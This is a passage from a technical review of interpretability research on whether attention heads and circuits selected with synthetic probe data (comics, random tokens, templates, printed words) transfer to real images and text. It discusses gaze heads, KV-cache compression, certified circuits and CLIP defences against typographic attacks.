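None of the four pairs that differ in query type is close to the median of 55. The wording of the question affects which heads are found much more when the researchers read attention from the last token than when they read it from the query. With the last token, changing the query leaves about as many shared heads as two random draws from layers 20 to 28 would. The query and answer tokens give similar lists of heads, while the last token gives a different one.

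Replacing comics with photographs, while keeping the layout and the question, left more than four fifths of the list of heads unchanged, which is encouraging for a team that generates its own questions. Changing the question removed more heads from the list than changing the pictures did, even with the more stable query tokens. Copying the benchmark's format is therefore more important than finding similar pictures.

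However, the lists are less stable near the top. For referring queries read from the query tokens, the comics and the photographs gave the same best head, but the overlap fell to about a third among the best three to eight heads. It settled at 80–85% once the lists included about 40 heads or more. This result is therefore much less reliable for choosing five heads to intervene on than for choosing 100.

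Park, Choi and colleagues found that short lists of heads were more stable than this, at least when the task stayed the same. They repeated their search on other benchmarks that ask for the location of a described object. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the top 20 heads from RefCOCO include 18 of the top 20 from Toloka, which has crowd-written questions, and 17 of the top 20 from RefSpatialBench, which stresses spatial relations. Two random lists of 20 would share about 0.35 heads on average. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a search with five to ten examples found nearly the same 20 heads as a search with 200.

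They also found, as Kadir and Sonntag did, that the attention source is the most important choice in the scoring rule. When they scored heads by attention from the prompt instead of from the answer, ablating the top 20 left Qwen3-VL-8B with an accuracy of 51.1% instead of 20.4%. Ablating the top 50 left it with similar accuracy under both rules, 7.2% with the prompt-based list and 9.3% with the answer-based list.

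A search can also return different heads from identical data if it measures something other than attention. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave four models several photographs at once and a question about one of them. They ranked the heads by how much attention each sent to the right photograph, and separately by how well a small trained network could identify that photograph from the head's output. The top 100 heads from each ranking had only 35 to 47 in common. On a separate benchmark, Visual Haystacks, ablating heads that were in both top 100s lowered accuracy most consistently. Ablating heads selected only by the output ranking lowered it little more than ablating random heads.

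### Existing pictures and generated ones

Kadir and Sonntag used only existing pictures and did not test generated ones. Comics look very different from photographs, but both are full of people, objects and backgrounds. Pictures from a program that scatters coloured shapes over a plain background differ from photographs much more than comics do. They might contain nothing for many heads to respond to, and the overlap of 84 heads does not rule that out. All 12 versions also rank heads by attention. A search that ranks heads by the effect of ablating them, as in the counting example, could be more sensitive to content.

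Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) later studied the same model with generated images in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They drew strips of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They selected heads by activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal activity from one run into another. Here they copied a head's query, the vector that determines what the head attends to, from a run in which the answer was in a different panel. If the model then gave the letter from that panel, the head had helped to direct the model to it.

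They kept 32 heads, of which 23 are among the 100 gaze heads from the comics, even though the pictures, the question and the selection method had all changed. Chance would give about three. But when they repeated the search with tasks that required the model to name a shape or a drawn object instead of reading a letter, they found partly different heads. Which heads are found therefore depends somewhat on what the model has to extract from the picture, even if the style of the picture matters less.

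### Hiding the image from the heads

A head's attention shows where it reads from, but not whether the model uses what it reads. Kadir and Sonntag therefore tested each of their 12 sets of 100 heads with two interventions, on ImageNet photographs they had not used in the search.

The first intervention tests whether the chosen heads are necessary. Kadir and Sonntag give the model a photograph and have it pick which of four things the photograph shows. They block the heads' attention to the image and measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls. They then subtract the fall on a photograph that shows none of the four things.

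The second one tests steerability, meaning whether the heads can control the answer. The model receives four photographs in a two-by-two grid, and each answer option belongs to one of them. Kadir and Sonntag force the heads to attend only to the correct photograph, then only to a wrong one. The score is the probability of the correct answer in the first case minus its probability in the second. A set of heads that fully controlled the answer would score close to 1.

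They compared each set with 20 matched random controls (random heads from the same layers), and the two sets with referring queries and query tokens with 250. The table leaves out the four sets that they found with answer tokens:

| Pictures in the search | Query | Attention source | Necessity | Steerability | Mean steerability of random controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | Ordinal | Last token | −0.009 | −0.003 | −0.039 |
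| Comics | Ordinal | Query tokens | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.061 |
| Comics | Referring | Last token | 0.002 | −0.303 | 0.303 |
| Comics | Referring | Query tokens | 0.116 | 0.173 | −0.086 |
| Photographs | Ordinal | Last token | −0.002 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Photographs | Ordinal | Query tokens | 0.036 | 0.169 | −0.056 |
| Photographs | Referring | Last token | −0.002 | −0.132 | 0.257 |
| Photographs | Referring | Query tokens | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.147 |

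The random controls had a mean necessity within 0.005 of zero. All four sets from the query tokens beat all their controls, and none of the sets from the last token did. The two best sets scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of their 250 controls. The choice of pictures made almost no difference. On photographs, heads found with comics scored 0.116 and heads found with photographs scored 0.126.

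"Necessity" is a strong word for an effect of this size. Blocking 100 heads' access to the image lowered the probability the model gave the correct answer from 0.995 to about 0.88, so the model depends on these heads to some extent but can usually do without them.

The effect does not come from general damage to the model. Kadir and Sonntag also hid the image from whole layers, from 400 random heads, and from heads that mostly attend to text, and none of these scored above 0.025. The 100 heads that attend most to images scored −0.002. Heads that attend strongly to images are therefore not necessarily the ones the model needs to answer questions about those images.

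The number of random controls limits how small the p-value in such a test can be. If *b* of *R* controls score at least as high as the chosen set, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*R* + 1), so with 20 controls it cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets, so they used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12. With 250 controls, the smallest possible corrected value is 12/251, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. They report that only two sets remain significant after the correction, but the other ten had only 20 controls each and could not have passed however strong their effect was.

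The last-token heads seem to be unnecessary because the model extracts information from the image before it reaches the last token. When Kadir and Sonntag hid the image from their best set of heads only while the model processed the question and the answer options, necessity was 0.140, as high as when they hid it throughout. When they hid it only at the last token, necessity was zero. This agrees with what Osaka and colleagues found for direct answers.

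It may also explain a disagreement about the answer tokens. Park, Choi and colleagues found their most damaging heads using the answer tokens, whereas in this test the heads from the query tokens were more necessary (0.116 and 0.126, against 0.030 and 0.010 for referring queries with answer tokens). A model probably has to use the image while it writes the coordinates of a box, but it can extract what it needs to pick one of four letters while it reads the question. If so, the best attention source depends on the form of the answer, which is one more reason to use the benchmark's answer format in the probe set.

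### Why one random draw misleads

None of the 12 sets, however, steered the model significantly better than random heads from the same layers. The gaze-head version of the search, on comics, scored almost exactly zero. Some random sets steered very well, with individual draws ranging from −0.34 to 0.84. Neither the layers of the heads nor their usual attention to the image explained which random sets worked.

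In the last row of the table, the chosen heads score 0.148 and the random controls average 0.147. Kadir and Sonntag's confidence interval for this average implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 between random draws. If the draws follow a normal distribution, a team that compares its heads with a single random set will, by chance alone, find them more than 0.1 better about a third of the time and more than 0.1 worse about as often.

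Kadir and Sonntag criticize both earlier papers for relying on one random draw. The objection matters much more for steering than for ablation. In the necessity test, the standard deviation between random draws was only 0.007, so almost any draw would have led to the same conclusion. Park, Choi and colleagues also ablated random sets of heads, of several sizes, in many models, and RefCOCO accuracy hardly changed.

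It is harder to say what the objection means for the original gaze-head result. Gandikota and Bau report random controls for sets of 5 to 200 heads, all of which redirected fewer than 16% of the answers. When they drew the control heads from the lower half of the gaze scores, without restricting the layers, the figure rose to 38.6%. The choice of control therefore matters, but every control remained far below the gaze heads' 83.1%. The gaze heads seem to have a special influence on free descriptions of comic strips. That influence did not extend to multiple-choice questions about a grid of photographs, which differed in both layout and answer format.

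The strength of the steering may also be responsible. Kadir and Sonntag added 10,000 to the attention scores for the chosen photograph and subtracted 10,000 from the others, as the published gaze-head code does. This reduces attention to the other photographs to zero. In a small pilot, they added and subtracted only 3. Because attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the scores, this still multiplies attention to the chosen photograph, relative to the others, by e⁶, or about 400. The heads from referring queries and query tokens scored 0.869 (comics) and 0.789 (photographs), while their random controls averaged −0.103 and 0.204. The pilot had only five controls per set, so it is limited evidence, but it suggests that very strong steering hides real differences between heads.

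### Eight benchmarks with new images and questions

Kadir and Sonntag next tested the four sets of heads from the query tokens on eight benchmarks that shared no images or prompts with the search. Seven were the benchmarks Park, Choi and colleagues had used, which cover counting, mathematics, spatial relations and object attributes, and the eighth was built from ImageNet. Kadir and Sonntag converted all eight to the same two tests, but their own audit showed that several conversions were flawed.

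For heads found with referring queries, the necessity scores pooled over the eight benchmarks were 0.225 when the search used comics and 0.211 when it used photographs. For heads found with ordinal queries, the scores were 0.143 and 0.161. The random controls scored between 0.011 and 0.023. The heads therefore mattered on new questions and images, and it again made little difference whether the search had used comics or photographs.

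The chosen heads also steered better than the random ones here, scoring 0.09 to 0.29 against −0.14 to 0.01. But Kadir and Sonntag drew only one random control per set for these benchmarks, a practice they criticize, so the steering comparison is weak evidence. This matters less for the necessity comparison, because random heads vary little on that test.

They then repeated the procedure on five more models, with a new search for each. All 25 sets of heads from the query or answer tokens were more necessary than their random control. The heads from the last token scored below 0.025 in four of the models, but in Qwen3.5-9B they scored 0.223, as high as the other sets, so the rule that last-token heads are unnecessary does not hold for every model.

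### Locating a component and changing it

A component can control a model's answer even when the model doesn't need that component. When Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues copied in their 32 heads' queries from another run, the answer moved to the other panel in 74.0% of cases. It never moved when they used random heads from the same layers, and it moved in 64.2% of cases with the 100 gaze heads from the comics. Yet when they stopped the 32 heads from attending to the image, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases, because tokens earlier in the prompt had also attended to the image. When they blocked that route as well, only 2.6% of the answers were still right.

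An ablation search could easily have missed these heads. They are among the best places in the model to redirect an answer, but removing them does little damage, so they would have ranked low.

Researchers had seen a similar gap between locating and changing facts stored in language models. Causal tracing locates a fact by damaging the model's input, restoring the original activity in one place at a time, and checking where the correct answer comes back. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that this gave no insight into which layer was best to edit when replacing a fact, although many people had expected it to. They could change a fact by editing weights far from where causal tracing had located it. They also tried several other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. For one of these, the tracing results were related to success,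 but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) asks whether a successful edit shows that researchers have found the right place. Kadir and Sonntag's random controls give a reason to doubt this, because if random heads steer the model just as well, successful steering is weak evidence that the chosen heads are the right ones.

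A team should therefore score candidate heads with the intervention it plans to use. If it plans to steer a head on the benchmark, it should steer each candidate on the probe set at the same strength. Rankings by attention or ablation may put other heads first, even when the probe set matches the benchmark perfectly.

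## Heads found on artificial text and tested on natural text

A probe set for a language model can be much simpler than drawings of coloured shapes, with only random tokens and some repetition. Suppose a program draws words at random and writes "lamp seven of drift green lamp". The best guess for the next word is "seven", because "seven" followed "lamp" the first time. Neither grammar nor knowledge of the world helps, so a model can beat chance only by copying from earlier in the text.

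Researchers call heads that copy in this way induction heads. At the second "lamp", an induction head attends to "seven", the word after the first "lamp", and makes the model more likely to write "seven" again. It can find "seven" because heads in earlier layers attend to the previous token and record at "seven" that the word before it was "lamp".

Random tokens contain no benchmark content, so a probe set made of them can't leak test content into the choice of heads. But repeating the tokens tests for little besides copying, so a researcher who uses this format has already assumed that copying matters for the real task. In natural text, a model can often predict a repeated word from the topic or a common phrase, so it might hardly need its induction heads there.

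### Four heads tested on web pages

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) tested whether such heads matter on real text. The probe set had 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair of tokens and ending with a repeat of the pair's first token. Xu kept the heads whose attention from that last token to the token the model should copy was at least 50 times the baseline for other positions. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, four of the 256 heads passed.

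On the random tokens, ablating these four heads lowered the model's accuracy from 4.8% to zero. Ablating the matched random control heads lowered it to 1.3%, so the chosen heads had only 1.4 times their effect. Given the control's result, 1.4 was the highest possible ratio, because accuracy cannot fall below zero.

Xu then ablated the same heads on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and measured the effect only where the next token had appeared earlier on the page. Ablating the four heads affected top-1 accuracy (how often the model's first choice is right) 7.5 times as much as ablating the matched random heads. It affected the correct token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) 13.5 times as much. The effects in Pythia 410M, a smaller model, were in the same direction.

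The heads that Xu chose using meaningless tokens also mattered on real pages, and more than their neighbours did. Xu gives only the ratios, so it is unclear how much they mattered. A ratio of 7.5 could mean losses of 30 and 4 points, or of 0.75 and 0.1 points.

Such a ratio also depends on which random heads are in the control, and Xu mostly used one draw. In a related test on Pythia 1B, the original draw of random heads raised accuracy on the random tokens from 4% to 36%, and Xu could not find out why. With eight more draws, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from under 1% to 28%.

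### Retrieval heads and memory

Heads found on random tokens have also had a practical use. While a language model writes, every head stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token, so that later tokens can attend to it. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and can take up more memory than the model itself. A head that attends only to nearby tokens doesn't need its old entries. Retrieval heads, which fetch information from anywhere in the input, do need them. (The visual retrieval heads of the last section do a similar job for images.)

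Researchers usually find retrieval heads with a planted-sentence test, also known as a needle in a haystack. They hide an unrelated sentence in a long document, ask the model about it, and record which heads attend to the sentence while the model repeats it. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RazorAttention*, instead repeated a string of 2,500 random tokens four times and gave each head two scores. The induction score is the head's attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the echo score is its attention to the earlier occurrence itself. They kept the full cache for the top 14% of heads by induction score and the top 1% by echo score.

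The other 85% of heads keep only the first four tokens, the most recent fifth of the text or the last 4,000 tokens (whichever is longer), and one extra entry that averages everything they dropped. For long inputs, the cache shrinks to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32 of its full size. It shrinks less for shorter inputs because of the 4,000-token minimum. At 10,000 tokens, about half the cache remains.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long documents, against H2O, which drops the tokens that have received the least attention:

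| Model | Full cache | RazorAttention | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 36.03 | 35.87 | 34.16 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 46.15 | 45.97 | 44.29 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 35.44 | 34.86 | 32.89 |

The losses were small, at most 0.6 points, though these models are now old. A fourth model, Baichuan2-13B, had no loss, but its result doesn't test the random-token probe, because the model's design let Tang and colleagues calculate each head's range from the weights.

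The average scores don't show that the choice of heads mattered, since keeping the full cache for any 15% of heads might have done as well. A smaller comparison tested this on one LongBench task, MultiFieldQA. The score was 46.94% with the full cache and 40.81% when every head kept only the last 4,000 tokens. Restoring the full cache for the retrieval heads raised the score to 45.48%, recovering about three quarters of the loss, while restoring it for random heads gave 40.7%, no improvement. This is only one task, with a single score for the random heads, but it is direct evidence that the heads chosen on random tokens were also the ones that mattered for questions about real documents.

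Tang and colleagues chose the share of heads to protect using the planted-sentence test, not the random tokens. They tried four values and settled on 14%. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 69.54% on that test with 5% of heads protected, 86.59% with 14%, and 87.05% with the full cache. Their planted-sentence results are therefore not an independent test of the method, though their LongBench results are independent of this choice.

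Random tokens also can't show which heads a model needs to combine the facts it has retrieved. *HeadKV* (2024), a later compression method, therefore changed the probe to require reasoning as well as copying.

### Four tasks in three models

Copying is a favourable case, because Xu found a small group of induction heads in every model tested. More complicated tasks gave less consistent results. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu compared OLMoE with two other models of about the same active size, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, on prompts like these:

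- **Indirect object:** "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to" (Anna).
- **Greater-than:** "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" (any number above 42).
- **Successor:** five days, months or numbers in order (the next one).
- **Variable binding:** "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in" (Paris).

For each task, Xu picked heads by an attention pattern that seemed to suit it, such as attention from the end of the prompt to the right city, and ablated them as a group. Xu also ablated the induction heads and the previous-token heads, which come from the random-token probe set. The table gives the main result for each task and model, as a change in accuracy in percentage points:

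| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token heads, −82 | Heads attending to the giver, −32 | Heads attending to the receiver, −18 |
| Greater-than | Heads attending to the first year, −69 | Heads attending to the first year, −1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Successor | Heads attending to the last item, −38 | Heads attending to the last item, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
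| Variable binding | Heads attending to the right city, +37 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

Ablating the same group of heads could hurt one model and help another. Ablating the previous-token heads nearly destroyed Pythia's performance on indirect objects, but raised OLMo's accuracy by 6 points and OLMoE's by 26. Some of the large effects are also weaker evidence that the chosen heads matter than they appear to be. Ablating five heads lowered OLMo's score by 81 points, but all five are in the first layer, which processes the raw input, and ablating five random heads there lowered it by 58 points on average.

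The strangest result is Pythia's 37-point gain in accuracy. It named the right city in 49% of cases, and in 86% after Xu ablated the five heads that seemed to locate the city. Each of the five lowered accuracy on its own. Four of them attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, whatever it was, and only secondarily to the city. When Xu excluded heads of this type and ablated five others, accuracy fell by 16 points, as expected if those heads do the task. The same fix failed in OLMo, where several of the heads that attend mostly to the first token helped do the task, and ablating their replacements changed almost nothing.

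Xu concludes that no two of the twelve combinations share both the same main group of heads and the same effect size. That is a bit strong, since previous-token heads were the main group for variable binding in both OLMo and OLMoE, with similar effects of −32 and −38. Still, a team can't assume that a selection rule that worked in one model will work in another.

Xu chose the task-specific heads on the same kind of prompt as the test, so their failures are evidence against choosing heads by where they attend, not against using artificial text. An ablation search on the same prompts would have shown that Pythia did better without those five heads.

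The previous-token heads, however, did have to transfer from random tokens to sentences, and they did so unevenly. They gave the main result in five of the twelve combinations. Xu found that ablating them on random tokens eliminated nearly all copying in all three models. That result did not indicate that the heads would help with indirect objects in Pythia and interfere in the other two models.

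### Different circuits that work equally well

Different models can do the same task with different heads, and something similar happens within a single model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) again used a copying task and varied only how common the words were. The model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should then produce the target. They made one version for each of four bands of word frequency and a fifth with words from all four. They searched for a circuit three times per version in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

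A circuit is a set of components and connections that can carry out a task largely on its own. The search starts with the whole model and tests one connection at a time, replacing its value with the value it would have had if the first five words had not been repeated. If the model's output hardly changes, the search drops that connection. The final circuits kept between about 3% and 31% of the connections, depending on the model.

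Most of the difference between the circuits found for rare and common words comes from the search itself, not from word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average only 36.6% of their combined connections, but two circuits from the same band, found with different samples of words, shared only 38.5%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found for only one band have an effect specific to that band. They started from the connections that all five versions shared, added those found for only one band, and measured how much accuracy rose. In the largest model, it rose by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the gain transferred. In the smallest, the gains were 12.2 and 9.9 points, so 81% transferred. The other three models fell in between. A high transfer percentage does not imply high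 accuracy. The smallest model, for example, copied rather poorly.

Whole circuits did not always transfer as well. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits found on the more common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The other models showed gaps of 5 to 14 points in the same direction. Circuits found on rarer words were slightly larger in most models, which may be why they transferred better. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the gap was reversed in four of the five models, so it would be rash to conclude that rare words make a better probe set.

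Such different selections can work equally well if some heads are redundant. Suppose heads A and B can both copy the target word, and either one is enough. If the search tests A first, it drops A because B still copies the word, and then it has to keep B. With a few different examples, the search may keep A and drop B instead. The two circuits then share neither head, but both can copy the word.

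The results fit this account. In the four larger models, the connections shared by all five versions were less accurate than a complete circuit, and using the connections that appeared in at least three versions closed at least 99% of that gap. Of the connections found in only one band, 87–93% appeared in only one of the three repeat searches. The method can also detect a real difference. When Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, the two circuits differed in both function and structure.

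Low overlap between two lists of components, like those in the last section, is therefore not in itself a sign of poor transfer. A team needs a component that works on the real data, and there may be several. But the circuits here had 400 to 3,600 connections, which left much more room for substitution than a team has when it picks a single head. Redundancy is also one reason an ablation search can miss a good head. If heads A and B do the same job, ablating A barely changes the score while B is intact.

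### From sentence templates to Wikipedia

All the tests in that study used generated text. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a circuit using templates and then tested it on natural sentences. They studied how Pythia 1B chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Using 400 such pairs, they found a circuit of 18 neurons (single units in the feed-forward blocks) and one attention head. The head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the verb's position.

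They measured the circuit's necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they ablate the circuit. To measure sufficiency, they run the model on one sentence of a pair, copy in the circuit's activity from a run on the second, and measure how far the model's preference shifts toward the second sentence's verb. On new pairs from the original template, the preference for the first sentence's verb (a difference in log probability) was +3.48 before the copy and −2.29 after it. It was −3.48 in a normal run on the second sentence, so sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%.

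| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Same template as the probe set | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The circuit did almost as well on the 80 Wikipedia sentences as on its own template. Yao and colleagues wrote the partner for each sentence by hand, switching the subject between singular and plural. New words also made little difference. Sufficiency was 82% with subjects not in the probe set and 85% with new verbs.

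A small change of form did much more damage. When Yao and colleagues added an adverb after "cabinet", so that the verb no longer came straight after a noun, sufficiency fell to 42%, and the model on average still preferred the original verb. Five other changes, such as an extra adjective or a longer phrase in the middle, left sufficiency between 81% and 88%. They suspect that the neurons that produce the verb form work only right after a noun phrase. This agrees with Kadir and Sonntag's finding for images that a new question changed their lists of heads more than new pictures did. A team that writes its own probe set could guard against this failure by varying sentence structure as well as words.

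Yao and colleagues also copied the circuit's activity between templates. Activity from the three longer templates worked well in simple sentences ("The key is"), with a sufficiency of 85–93%. In the opposite direction, sufficiency was only 53–59%. One possible reason is that the verb directly follows the subject in a simple sentence, so the head doesn't have to carry the subject's number across any distance. This may be a warning against very plain probe sets, but Yao and colleagues never searched for a circuit on the simple sentences, so it is unknown how well such a circuit would have transferred.

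The head they found is specific to one stage of one model's training. After 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, Pythia 1B already handled agreement well, but two other heads carried most of the information. In ten versions of the smaller Pythia 410M, trained from different random starting points, the leading head differed nearly every time. A team that updates its model has to run its search again, even if the model's scores haven't changed.

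### A guarantee for small changes to the probe set

A handful of examples may tip a search towards one head or another. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to identify choices that are safe from this, and it works with any search. The method deletes each example in the probe set with probability *p*, runs the search on the rest, and repeats both steps 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if the search selects it often enough to conclude, after allowing for chance, that it would be selected in more than a share τ of such runs.

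Now suppose somebody changes *r* of the examples. A run that deletes all of the changed examples gives the same result as before, and this happens with probability *p*ʳ. The changes can therefore lower the component's share of the vote by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. It still has a majority as long as τ − (1 − *p*ʳ) is at least one half, which gives

*r* ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*.

Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6 for photographs, which gives *r* = 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single image. For the greater-than task in the language model GPT-2 Small, they used τ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.99, which gives *r* = 50. The probe set has 100 prompts, but at this setting each run keeps only one of them on average. The guarantee applies to the outcome of the vote, not to an ordinary search on all 100 prompts.

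The paper's theorem states that the method would certify the same components again after *r* changes, but the proof shows only that a certified component keeps its majority. Its share of the vote may still drop below τ, in which case the method would leave it out.

The guarantee covers only which components the method selects, not what they do on real data. It limits the effect of a few examples that are unrepresentative by chance, which is part of the sampling error described earlier, but it doesn't limit the effect of the mismatch between generated and real data. In the earlier example, ablating head A helped only on drawings, but the method would still certify that head because it would win nearly every vote.

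Anani and colleagues report that stable components do transfer better in practice. They tested circuits for a harder version of the indirect-object task on prompts with distracting clauses that were not in the probe set. The certified circuit was 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. On the greater-than task, both reached 100%, and the certified circuit used 80% fewer connections.

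The 6-point difference was measured on 100 test prompts, and some of it is probably selection bias. For each set of test prompts, Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of τ and *p* and reported the one with the highest accuracy on those same prompts. The ordinary search had no such settings to tune, though they also picked the best circuit size for both methods on the test prompts.

Certified circuits showed their largest gains on photographs chosen to fool image classifiers. They recognized the object in 94% of these photographs, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the whole model. But each circuit was tested only on pictures of the class it was meant to recognize, so a crocodile circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would have scored 100%.

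## Components found on generated images and tested on photographs

Gandikota and Bau tested transfer by finding their gaze heads on comic strips and then steering the same heads on COCO photographs. Kadir and Sonntag tested replication by running their whole search once on comics and once on photographs, then comparing the two lists of heads to see whether they were similar.

A finding can replicate on photographs without transferring to them, or the reverse. Suppose searches on drawings and on photographs each find about ten heads in the middle layers that do most of the counting. The pattern has replicated, but the two searches may have found different heads, and ablating the ten found on drawings might have no effect on counting in photographs. Conversely, a head found on drawings might transfer, in that it also helps on photographs, even though a search on photographs would have found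 another head that helps twice as much.

A transfer test measures only the chosen component's gain on real data. A replication that covers every candidate measures each one's gain on both synthetic and real data, so it can also be used to estimate the mismatch *b*. For a team that has already chosen a head, a transfer test provides more direct evidence.

### Written words that mislead CLIP

Some of the clearest transfer tests use CLIP, an image model that many larger systems rely on to process pictures. CLIP turns images and short texts into vectors. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's vector with the vectors for phrases such as "A photo of a tabby cat", one for each class, and picks the closest. CLIP learned from images with accompanying text, and it also learned to read words in images. Writing "tiger" on a photograph of something else may therefore cause CLIP to classify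 it as a tiger, which researchers call a typographic attack.

The three usual test sets of realistic attacks are small because somebody has to make the attacks by hand, whereas a program can print misleading words on any number of photographs. RTA-100 has 1,000 images, Disentangling has 180 and PAINT has 110, each with a word handwritten on a Post-it note.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the heads that carry written words into CLIP's class token, an extra token whose final state becomes the vector for the whole image. To rank the heads, they printed text at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that had contained little text. A head's score is the share of the class token's attention to the image that falls on the printed region. If the class token in one head puts 40% of its attention on itself, 45% on the printed region and 15% on the rest of the image,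 the head's score for that photograph is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

A head that always attends to the bottom edge would also score well, whether or not it has anything to do with reading. The rest of the procedure guards against this by measuring what each head does to accuracy. It uses ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes, and a copy in which every photograph has the name of a wrong class printed at a random position. Hufe and colleagues go down the ranking and ablate one head after another, setting its contribution to the class token to zero:

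- If ablating a head doesn't raise accuracy on the copy, they restore it and move on.
- If it does, they keep it ablated, as long as the total loss on the unaltered photographs stays below one percentage point.
- They stop at the first helpful head that would break this limit, or after ten heads in a row have failed to help.

They did this for five sizes of CLIP, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, and ablated between 8 and 29 heads in each. The table gives the change in accuracy under attack, in percentage points, on ImageNet-100 photographs with words printed on them. The search had not used these photographs.

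| Model | Heads ablated | Printed words | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | +19.9 | +12.0 | +31.1 | +14.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | +20.3 | +16.6 | +10.0 | +14.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | +21.3 | +15.2 | +26.7 | +21.8 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | +22.1 | +12.0 | +9.4 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | +16.7 | +11.9 | +20.0 | +21.8 |

Heads chosen with printed words helped against handwritten words in all fifteen cases. The average gain on RTA-100, by far the largest of the three sets, was 13.5 points, about two thirds of the 20.1 points on printed words. But the gain on printed words predicted individual results poorly. ViT-G, for example, gained the most on printed words and the least on Disentangling.

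Selection bias is a minor issue. Every model gained more than 20 points on the photographs used in the search, and the gains on new photographs were not much smaller.

Hufe and colleagues didn't ablate random heads from the same layers for comparison, so the table alone doesn't establish that the choice of heads mattered. Two other results suggest that it did. When they forced the class token in the chosen heads to attend more to itself and less to the image, the printed words gradually lost their influence. The ablation also lowered accuracy on IIIT5K, a word-recognition benchmark, by 8 to 30 points, while accuracy on ordinary photographs mostly stayed within a point of the original. The heads evidently process text in general, not only the text that the program printed.

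Ablating the heads works better than an older defence, Defense-Prefix, on some real test sets but not others. Defense-Prefix, by Azuma and Matsui, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains an extra token that goes in front of each class name. Hufe and colleagues trained it for ViT-L on the same synthetic data of printed words that they used to choose the heads. Ablating the heads gained more on RTA-100 (16.6 points against 7.8) and PAINT (14.5 against 10.0), but Defense-Prefix gained more on Disentangling (32.2 against 10.0).

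A program that detects and blurs text beat the ablation on printed words for all five models, although it has to run on every image. Hufe and colleagues did not report how well it works on handwriting. They also warn that the ablation may be less effective in vision-language models, because it changes only the class token and many of these models also use the tokens for individual image regions.

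### Features instead of heads

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) built a similar defence from learned features in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. The two teams overlap, so this is not fully independent evidence. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Here it used a dictionary of 49,152 features to rewrite the 768 numbers for each token in the last layer of a small CLIP model.

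To find the features that respond to text, they compared ImageNet-100 photographs with copies that had printed words on them. They kept every feature whose average activity was higher on the copies by at least a set threshold, and added any feature that pointed in a similar direction to one of these. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. Ablating them cost 0.7 points of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Accuracy under attack rose on all three handwritten sets:

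| Test set | No defence | Features ablated | Defense-Prefix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PAINT | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Disentangling | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

This is another case of transfer, because Joseph and colleagues tuned the method on ImageNet-100 and then applied the same features to the handwritten notes. The evidence is strong for Disentangling, where the gain of 25 points corresponds to about 45 images, and fairly strong for RTA-100. On PAINT the gain is only about four images. Joseph and colleagues say their method beats the previous best on PAINT, Defense-Prefix, but the difference is about one image out of 110.

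### Only the words were synthetic

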